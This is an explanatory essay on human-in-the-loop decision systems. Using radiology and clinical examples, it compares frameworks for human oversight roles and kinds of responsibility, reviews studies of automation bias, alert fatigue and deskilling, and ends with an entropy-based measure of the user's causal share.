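# Human-in-the-loop decision systems: how the user's role affects responsibility, causality and risk assessment

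## What part can a person play in an algorithmic decision?

A human-in-the-loop decision system is one in which a person and an algorithm both contribute to a decision. For example, radiologists read scans that a program has marked, judges see risk scores before sentencing, lenders look at credit ratings, and some paralysed people move a robotic arm using software that interprets their brain signals. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies that require a person to oversee or take part in algorithmic decisions.

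The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different roles. The person may write the decision, approve it, choose it from a list, or be able to stop it from another room. Who caused a bad outcome and who is responsible for it depend a good deal on the person's role.

### A radiologist and a marked scan

A radiologist may open a chest X-ray that a program has already analysed. The program might have drawn a box around a pale spot in the left lung, attached a confidence score and listed a few likely findings. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework from the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, contains a similar practice case. Its fictional hospitals also have a faster track for images that the program rates as normal with confidence above 0.95. The program drafts the report for these images, and the radiologist can accept the draft with one click. In the eye-tracking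 study *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), real readers reported chest X-rays in free text, in an empty template, and in a template that an AI model had already filled in.

A hospital can give the radiologist different roles in using the same program. With a *sign-off*, no report goes out until she signs it. With a *veto*, the report goes to the ward ten minutes after the program writes it, whether or not she has read it, unless she stops it. With a *choice*, the program offers her three drafts (infection, possible tumour, old scar) and she picks one. In a *dialogue*, she and the program take turns. She enters that the patient has lost weight, the program prompts her to check whether the spot was there last year, she marks the place on the old film, and the program measures the growth and prompts her again. Under an *audit*, reports go out unread,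 and once a month she checks a sample to see whether the program's settings need changing.

Current practice varies across this range. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) cites two breast-screening trials in which AI did part of the reading and human reading fell by 44% and 46% with no loss of diagnostic performance. A radiologist remained accountable in both. But *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that the Vara system received European certification in September 2026 to issue reports on normal breast screens with no direct radiologist review. Whether a radiologist signs the final report is therefore something to check at each hospital.

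The hospital's choice of arrangement depends on more than how good the program is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. Developers can make a very capable system stop for permission before every step, or let a mediocre one run unattended if its task is simple enough.

### In the loop and on the loop

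Engineers have usually classified these arrangements by their degree of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this approach to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined it in 2000, and the car industry has its own levels, from fully manual to fully automated driving. Feng and colleagues propose a scale for AI agents that names each level after the user's remaining role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs all the work. At successively higher levels, the user is a collaborator, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver of certain risky steps, and finally an observer.

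Scales like these measure how much authority the machine has. Baum and Laux (2026) object in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that such scales overlook a break between two levels. At level five of the refined ten-level scale, the computer acts if the person approves. At level six, it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. The scale treats this as one more step of the same size, but for the radiologist it is the difference between the sign-off and the veto. If she does nothing, the computer acts only at level six.

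Their own definitions build on that difference. A person is *in the loop* of a decision process if the process can never produce a decision that takes effect without her contribution. A person is *on the loop* if the process produces its decision by default, without anyone outside it intervening, but she could prevent, change or override the result by intervening. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The sign-off puts the radiologist in the loop even if she signs every draft without reading it, because the definition depends on whether the process needs her contribution, not on how well she makes it.

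A person who acts as a switch can matter as much in a single case as one who acts as a gate. When the radiologist vetoes a report and sends out a corrected one, the corrected report would not exist without her, so she was as necessary for that patient as any signatory. If she watches and lets a report pass, the same report would have gone out without her. Baum and Laux do not conclude that her watching was useless. She would still have stopped a faulty report, and being ready to do so is a large part of useful supervision.

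Overseers on the loop differ in when they can act. A *synchronous* overseer can act before the decision takes effect, an *asynchronous* one reviews decisions afterwards and can improve only later ones, and an *anticipatory* one sets limits in advance. In the training case, the program compares each signed report with its own reading and flags large disagreements for a second look. If the hospital holds flagged reports until a second reader has checked them, that reader is synchronous, even if the check takes a day. If the report has already reached the ward and treatment has begun, she is asynchronous. Only a synchronous overseer can become necessary for a particular decision by stepping in.

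The anticipatory overseer resembles an ordinary designer, but on this account she works on a live process in a particular setting and can revise her limits after seeing their effects. A senior radiologist might rule that the program may report alone only above 0.95 confidence and never on a patient with a history of cancer, then tighten the rule if the results disappoint her. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this mode for software agents that take many small actions in a row. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she approved each reply, she might as well write them herself, and if she checked only the monthly totals, she would miss a single message that disclosed something confidential. She therefore writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must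 consult her, then inspects its logs and revises the rules.

These labels depend on where one draws the boundary of the decision. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If the task is only to move the lift up and down, no person has been in the loop since lift operators left, but if it includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. Baum and Laux make the same point with a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, lets her override its route, and brakes in an emergency faster than she could react. She is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but for emergency braking she can only adjust the sensitivity beforehand. Likewise, a radiologist who signs every report may have no part in deciding whose scan comes up first if a program sorts the queue.

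Crootof and colleagues use "in the loop" broadly, for anyone who can change, approve or implement an individual decision, including people others would place "on the loop". They chose this definition because lawmakers tend to think that way, but they call it misleading because it leaves out the people who picked the training data, set the thresholds and bought the system.

They also list nine purposes a person might serve: correcting errors, keeping the system running or shutting it down in an emergency, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of those affected, bearing liability, showing that somebody took care, slowing the process, preserving a job, and connecting the system with its users. What the person needs depends on the purpose. A radiologist's signature is enough if a hospital mainly wants somebody to hold liable, but to reduce missed tumours, the radiologist needs the time and courage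 to disagree with the system.

### Is the judgment her own?

A person's position in the process doesn't show how she formed her judgment, so Baum and Laux also ask whether she could, in principle, have formed the same judgment by other means. If she could, person and machine are *complementary*. Their examples include a radiologist who reviews a mammogram after a program has flagged it, and a judge who weighs a risk score alongside everything else in the file. If her judgment could not have had the same content without the machine, the two are *hybrid*. For example, a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only because an augmented-reality display draws them over the patient has no unaided view to compare with the display.

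A person's part in an algorithmic decision depends on more than whether they are in or on the loop. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care doctor who supervises an early-warning system from outside. She is on the loop because she can override the system, but after long use she has learned to identify danger the way it does, and she brings that habit to her decisions to overrule it. This makes her a weaker check than her position suggests.

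The chest X-ray looks like an easy case of the complementary kind, since the radiologist has the film and knows how to read it. But the test is whether she could check the film in principle, so she passes it even on a day when she looks only where the box is. The film may also not remain the main evidence. Beger and colleagues expect software to combine images with genetic data, tissue samples and health records, and radiologists have no formal training in genomics. A radiologist who signs off a conclusion drawn from all of these can check the part she was trained for but must take much of the rest on trust.

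### Counting the choices that matter

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort the same arrangements by how many of the person's answers can change the result. They use the *oracle machine* from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a computer can work out in principle. An oracle machine is a program that stops at certain points, sends a question to an outside source, and continues with whatever answer it receives. In their model, the person is the outside source. The only assumption is that the developer cannot know her answer in advance and has to build the program around it. Her answer may be wrong, and she may give a different one tomorrow.

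Many questions that a program puts to a person make no difference, so the classification counts only *real queries*. A question is a real query if the computation forks on the answer and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. The person may also halt the machine when it asks her something, but a halt without output does not count as one of the outputs. This gives three setups:

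- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The person can let the machine finish or stop it, and has no other influence on what it produces.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one, at the end, and her answer is the output.
- In *involved interaction* there is more than one, and possibly no limit fixed in advance.

Their example is a route planner in a car. If it shows the driver one route to accept or reject, her role is trivial monitoring. If she chooses from several routes, such as the fastest, the most economical and the one with regular fuel stops, her role is endpoint action. In involved interaction, she starts by telling the planner that she wants to visit her sibling. The planner prompts her to say when, then what she needs to bring, then who is coming along. It processes each answer before the next question, which depends on what she has said. It may end by proposing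 the train, or a date nearer the sibling's birthday.

Whether a question is a real query can depend on the other questions asked. Suppose a machine has to guess a whole number *n*, which is the sum of two unknown whole numbers *m* and *k*. Its first question is whether *m* is even. The answer rules nothing out, since *n* could still be any whole number. Its second question is whether *k* is even, and the two answers together determine whether *n* is odd or even. The second question is a real query only because the first came before it, so an inspector who looked at each question on its own would miss it.

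A long series of questions does not guarantee involved interaction in the full sense either. If a program always asks the radiologist the same twenty yes-or-no questions, it could in theory show her every possible result at once and let her choose, which is close to an endpoint action. Asking the questions is the only practical method, because the list would have 2<sup>20</sup> entries, a little over a million. It is worse if the program ignores her answers. If it produces the same report whether or not she ticks "no nodule", she makes no choice by answering.

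Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction where feasible, because it gives the person more chances to use what she knows and to catch a fault before the end. They accept that a long exchange makes it harder to trace the result to any one contribution. The classification describes what a design allows the person to change, so a tired radiologist can still go through an involved interaction without paying attention.

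### What a signature amounts to

Applied to the radiologist, the two schemes line up fairly well until they reach the signature.

| Arrangement | Baum and Laux | Chiodo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off: she signs, or no report goes out | In the loop | Trivial monitoring |
| Sign-off: she signs, or writes her own report | In the loop | Endpoint action |
| Veto: the report goes out unless she stops it | On the loop, synchronous | Trivial monitoring |
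| Choice: she picks one of three drafts | In the loop | Endpoint action |
| Dialogue: many exchanges before a report | In the loop | Involved interaction |
| Audit: she reviews a monthly sample | On the loop, asynchronous | Out of the loop for any single report |

Baum and Laux consider the radiologist to be in the loop even if she can only approve or reject the report. Chiodo and colleagues class this role as trivial monitoring, which they equate with being on the loop. The two schemes differ because they treat a refusal differently. Baum and Laux focus on her power to refuse, which means that no report takes effect without her. Chiodo and colleagues don't count a halt as an outcome, so the process can only produce the report the program drafted, which she can release or block but not change.

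The person's role has legal consequences because Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the restriction still applies when human monitoring is trivial, so a company cannot escape it by hiring someone to click "accept". Baum and Laux think the most natural reading of Article 22 requires a person in the loop, and they criticize the wording because someone who merely rubber-stamps decisions would satisfy it. They think a well-prepared overseer on the loop, which they read Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring, may protect people better.

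The choice of scheme also affects how one describes the radiologist's part in a missed tumour. Under the sign-off, every wrong report that reached a patient needed her signature, and a scheme that classes her role as monitoring makes that easy to forget. But if she could only refuse to sign, she had no part in writing the error, and "in the loop" alone suggests more influence than she had. It seems best to use "in the loop" only for the causal fact that the decision requires her, and to state separately what she could change.

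Much of the disagreement disappears once we ask what happens after the radiologist rejects the draft report. A hospital is unlikely to leave the patient without any report. If she writes her own instead, the process can produce different reports, and under the definition of a real query her click becomes an endpoint action. Two departments with identical screens could therefore fall into different classes because one returns rejected drafts to the radiologist and the other discards them.

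### Responsibility, intent and risk

The question of whether the radiologist was responsible can mean any of four things. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish them in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, drawing on a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

*Role responsibility* means the duties that come with a position. The radiologist has a duty to check the drafts she signs. Porter and colleagues add that a duty should be clear, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If the hospital allows her only a few seconds per film, her duty to check is not achievable.

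*Causal responsibility* is how much difference a person's action made to the outcome. Porter and colleagues need only a yes-or-no version, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. Suppose a patient goes home untreated because the program missed a spot on the film, the radiologist signed off, and nobody read the film a second time. Her signature and the program's miss are both causes under this test.

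A person is *morally responsible* for an outcome if it is fair to blame or praise them for it. This usually requires that they were a cause of the outcome, could realistically have acted otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. For blame, Porter and colleagues also require that the person fell short of a duty or of the care people owe one another. A radiologist who read a film carefully but missed a spot that no colleague would have seen is therefore a cause of the resulting harm but doesn't deserve blame for it.

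*Legal responsibility*, or liability, means that the law can make her pay, punish her or order her to do something. To hold her liable for negligence, the patient must show that she owed a duty of care, that she breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty was meant to prevent that kind of harm.

Causation is normally necessary for both blame and liability, but never enough for either. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that the law can still hold someone vicariously responsible without any causal contribution, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. The program itself can have tasks and be a cause, but Porter and colleagues exclude it from moral and legal responsibility because it cannot choose to act differently and no legal system treats it as a person.

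*Intent* is what someone means to bring about by acting. The radiologist means to sign the report and to describe the film correctly, but she does not mean to send a patient home with an undiagnosed tumour. Criminal law in common-law countries generally requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, so a radiologist who kept approving drafts she knew were unreliable might be guilty of an offence even if she didn't want anyone to be harmed.

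A *counterfactual* is a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. One example is "If she had refused to sign, the draft would not have gone out", which the hospital's rules are enough to establish. Another is "If there had been no box on the left lung, she would have noticed the shadow on the right", which needs support from evidence about how people read marked films.

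Chiodo and colleagues use *risk* to mean the chance that some harm occurs, including damage of any kind. In the radiology department, this includes the chance that a patient with a tumour goes home with a clean report. A risk assessment covers all the films the department will read, whereas questions of blame and liability usually concern one film it has already read. The radiologist's signature lowers the risk only to the extent that she would refuse or correct wrong drafts.

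## How does a machine's advice change what the person decides?

A draft report affects what the radiologist notices when she checks it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. The radiologist might report a harmless shadow as a tumour because the program marked it, when she would otherwise have dismissed it. She might also miss a tumour she would have found alone, because the program marked nothing. A remedy for the first mistake may not prevent the second.

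### Advice and the threshold for acting

Letting advice change a decision is often reasonable. Suppose 10 of every 100 films show a tumour, and the program marks 90% of the films with a tumour and 10% of those without one. It will mark 18 films, of which 9 show a tumour, so a mark raises the chance of a tumour from 10% to 50%. One of the 82 unmarked films shows a tumour, so the absence of a mark lowers the chance to about 1.2%.

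She then orders a CT scan if she thinks the chance of a tumour is above her *threshold for acting*, the chance above which a scan seems worthwhile. If missing a tumour is 19 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Advice normally changes her estimate of the chance, but it may also change her threshold. Missing a tumour that the machine marked is harder to explain afterwards than missing an unmarked one, so she may order a scan for a marked spot even when she thinks the chance of a tumour is only 2%.

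The mark becomes a problem when she relies on it instead of reading the film herself. An unmarked film has a 1.2% chance of containing a tumour before she reads it, and her reading should raise or lower that chance. If she skims films because they are unmarked, she will probably miss the one in 82 with a tumour, which it is her job to catch.

### False alarms and silence

Radiologists often follow wrong suggestions in experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and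 46%. These figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of real products.

The same review describes an eye-tracking study of the opposite mistake. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. Their gaze patterns changed only when the prompts were wrong. The study was small and its test set contained unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that AI can mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer as well as by marking the wrong place.

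One proposed remedy is *selective prediction*, in which the program withholds doubtful predictions and tells the user to decide alone. Developers have usually tested it in simulations that assume people will then act as if there were no program. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, checked that assumption with 259 American clinicians. Each clinician decided how to treat patients in three written cases without AI and then six with it. The cases described hospital patients who were short of breath from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw every prediction. The other half saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the harmful predictions and a few correct ones.

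The results for the conditions with potentially harmful predictions were:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when treatment was not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment. But clinicians missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the bad predictions, even though they had ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction was not an opinion either way. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a "no", or that the conditions still shown on the screen came to mind more easily.

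Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support and by only 2 points among those who had. Experience may not explain this gap, because the experienced group also included more physicians and the study was too small to test the difference. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, whereas a real product would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong and would presumably do so less accurately.

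### How often do doctors catch bad advice?

Doctors did better when the bad advice was extreme and they had time to think. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing a nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the AI's recommended doses, and could then revise their own. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made two of the six dangerously high or low.

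The doctors also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if one also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion, assuming the senior doctor would have stopped the dose.

Eye tracking worked for half of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, with an average of 960 fixations against 700. They did not look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the patient's chart or monitor to work out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised a strange dose and rejected it without investigating. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse then argued for the AI's recommendation, and two junior doctors changed their minds and accepted it.

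The 83% is probably higher than it would be on a real ward. The doctors had no time pressure, the doses were extreme, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. Unsafe advice was also common, at a third of cases. If only one recommendation in fifty were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 17 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. Stopping a safe dose isn't always a mistake, since the doctors disagreed widely about doses before they saw any advice, but a hospital might not tolerate so many interruptions for long.

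Errors in fluent text may be harder to catch. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 85% with sound advice and 73% with the planted errors, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Since the scores cover all six cases, the errors probably lowered scores by more than that on the three affected cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

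A doctor who agrees with wrong advice might have reached the same diagnosis without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened. The assistant always produced suggestions, but in a random set of consultations the doctor couldn't see them. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 39% of the time if it was hidden.

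Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, because the same misleading symptoms led both doctor and machine to the wrong diagnosis. Seeing the advice added at most 17 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance (*P* = .09). An auditor who blamed the assistant for every shared error would overstate its influence about threefold. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the correct one, from 62% to 75%. However, one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, and the unassisted doctors weren't allowed to look anything up.

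Evidence from real clinics is thin. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which a classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This counts against wholesale copying, at least in that setting. But nobody planted errors in the chatbot's assessments, so the trial doesn't show how the doctors would have responded to bad ones.

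### Alert fatigue and the cost of overriding

Electronic health records often give advice as pop-up warnings about allergies, doses or dangerous drug combinations. People who see too many of these warnings stop considering each one, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms make overriding alerts a habit, and cites override rates above 90% for medication alerts. Alert fatigue is the reverse of automation bias, because the person ignores the system even when it is right.

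Clinicians' habit of overriding alerts is understandable when the alerts are poor. Independent researchers found that the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had already installed, missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false, or roughly seven false alarms for each real case. The number of alerts seems to matter too. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) summarises a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. That finding rests partly on the nurses' own reports, and busier wards may differ in other ways.

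Doctors can have good reasons to override an alert, so a high override rate alone does not show that they are ignoring good advice. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The most common reason they gave was that they would measure the blood pressure again, a sensible response to one high reading.

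Doctors may also know something that the alert leaves out. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes might make a common type of painkiller risky. Doctors overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had taken such painkillers before, but only 4% of the rest. Presumably many of them reasoned that the patient had already tolerated the drug.

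The effort of overriding an alert also affects whether people follow it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions that a rule-based program had flagged at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital. Some flags were reminders that the doctor could ignore, and just 1% of those prescriptions were stopped before issue. Others required the doctor to revise the prescription or write down a reason, and 54% of those were stopped. For hard stops, which required a revision, the figure was 97%. The hospital used different levels for different problems, so effort doesn't explain the whole difference, but it very likely explains some of it.

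Requiring doctors to write a reason did not guarantee much of a check. The system stopped only 3% of the prescriptions for which they wrote one. If a pharmacist was online, she was on the loop, with 30 seconds to object before the prescription went out by default. Pharmacists reviewed about 1% of the flagged prescriptions and disapproved 220 of them. Doctors rejected 60 of these objections, and 58 of those prescriptions went out.

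Making every alert a hard stop would prevent more bad prescriptions, but it would also block doctors who had good reasons to override. A hospital therefore needs to know how often its alerts are right before deciding how difficult they should be to dismiss.

### When does the person add something?

On average, a person and a machine together do better than the person alone, but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. The most recent meta-analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, combines 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations.

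AI agents did the searching and data extraction for this meta-analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The studies also varied greatly, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital. Still, the pattern matches the same team's 2024 meta-analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI and almost entirely different studies. It also fits an early trial of fifty doctors, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%.

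Some simple arithmetic shows why a capable person can make a good machine worse. Let *a* be the share of cases that the machine gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. The accuracy of the pair is then

*a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *sa*.

A person who can override a machine improves on its accuracy only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the machine's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors she corrects, and *s* is the share of its right answers she changes to wrong ones. If the machine is right 75% of the time, *c* must be more than three times *s*. If it is right 95% of the time, *c* must be more than 19 times *s*. A doctor whose overrides were useful with last year's program could therefore do harm with a more accurate one this year, even if her own judgment hasn't changed.

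The 2024 results reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) fit this reasoning. The person and the AI together outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the stronger of the two, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. The person needs some way to tell which of the machine's answers to change. She may have information it lacks, such as what a patient has just told her, or she may know that it handles a certain type of case badly.

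The machine can help by being less confident when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) paired people with AI systems that were all 66% accurate but differed in the probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one. For each increase of 10 percentage points in that probability, the pair's accuracy relative to the better of the person or the AI alone was about 2 points higher.

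Splitting the work may also help. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results, even compared with the stronger partner working alone, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. They describe this as a lead for future experiments because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

The best evidence that AI support can improve a service comes from medical imaging. The Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI, which Sánchez reviews, randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and gave the radiologists much less work. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76. Because the trial had no group in which the AI read alone, it shows that AI-supported reading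 did better than standard reading, but not how much the radiologists contributed beyond the AI.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis because a radiologist can check a box drawn on an image with little effort, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

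A common proposal is for doctors to reach their own judgment before they see the machine's. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested the order in a randomised trial with a version of GPT customised for collaboration. Clinicians scored 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources when the AI gave the first opinion, and 6.8 points higher when it gave the second. The difference between the two orders favoured seeing the AI first but was not statistically significant. The intensive-care doctors committed to a dose before they saw the advice, and they still changed their prescriptions in 46% of cases.

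These results don't settle whether reading first protects people against wrong advice in particular. But reading first does leave a record of what the doctor would have done alone, and without that record it is much harder to tell afterwards whether the advice made a difference.

Explaining a machine's advice sometimes improves people's decisions and sometimes doesn't. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no help or with a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help, while the other two formats made no significant difference. The list was also the most misleading format. When its top diagnosis was wrong,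 radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for step-by-step reasoning.

Part of the benefit came from better answers, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. They point out that this also removed the cases where the format could matter most.

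Explanations may work better when people find out whether the advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 told participants the correct answers as they went along. With explanations but no feedback, human–AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the interval around that estimate included zero. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so the difference may have other causes. Feedback is also hard to arrange in a hospital, where a radiologist may not learn for years, if ever, that she missed a tumour.

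General training in AI does not seem to be enough to keep people from following bad advice. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had all taken a 20-hour AI course, and errors planted in the AI's advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course made the doctors less likely to be misled.

A warning attached to each case looks more promising. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training received ChatGPT-5.1 advice that contained errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the advice. But the traffic light is also machine advice, and doctors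 could learn to stop checking the model's answer whenever the light is green.

### Loss of skill

Using AI may also change how well people work without it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which a program that marks suspicious growths in real time raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

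Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI program. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

This is one study with no control group, and the patients who had colonoscopies without AI after the change may have differed from those who had them before. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal and proposes that hospitals regularly measure how well their doctors perform unaided. If the decline is real, a hospital cannot assume that its doctors will perform as well as they used to when the program fails. Earlier comparisons of doctors working with the program and doctors working alone would also be out of date, because the doctors' unaided performance would have worsened since.

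## How much of the outcome does the user cause on average?

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposed a measure of the user's average share of causal responsibility for outcomes, from 0% to 100%. It is calculated from a record of what the system recommended and what the user did. It needs no comparison group, unlike studies of automation bias, which compare people's decisions with and without advice. The paper's main example was a weapon that picks out targets under an operator's control, but the measure applies equally to a radiologist who reads marked films. The average covers many decisions, whereas the formula 1/(N+1) measures one person's part in a single known event.

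### Entropy and the user's share

The measure is based on *entropy*, which is how uncertain one is, on average, about something before finding it out. If X can turn out in several ways, each with its own probability *p*, its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads will usually be right. If it always lands heads, the entropy is 0.

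Let Y be the program's classification of a film (marked or unmarked) and X the radiologist's action (ordering a CT scan or not). H(X) is an observer's uncertainty about her action before learning anything about the film. H(X|Y), the *conditional entropy*, is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer knows whether the program marked the film. The user's share is

H(X|Y) / H(X).

Her share is 0% if the mark always determines what she does, because no uncertainty remains, and 100% if the mark doesn't help predict what she does. One can calculate the remaining uncertainty from records as H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the four combinations of mark and action.

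Suppose the program marks half the films, and the radiologist follows it on 90% of the films in each group, marked and unmarked. She then orders a scan for half the patients, so H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit. The four combinations have probabilities of 45%, 5%, 5% and 45%, which makes H(X,Y) 1.47 bits. Her share is 1.47 − 1 = 0.47, or about 47%. If she followed the program on 99% of the films in each group, her share would be about 8%.

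The 47% is a share of the uncertainty about the user's actions, not of the cases she decided, so it can be this high even though she departs from the program in only one case out of ten.

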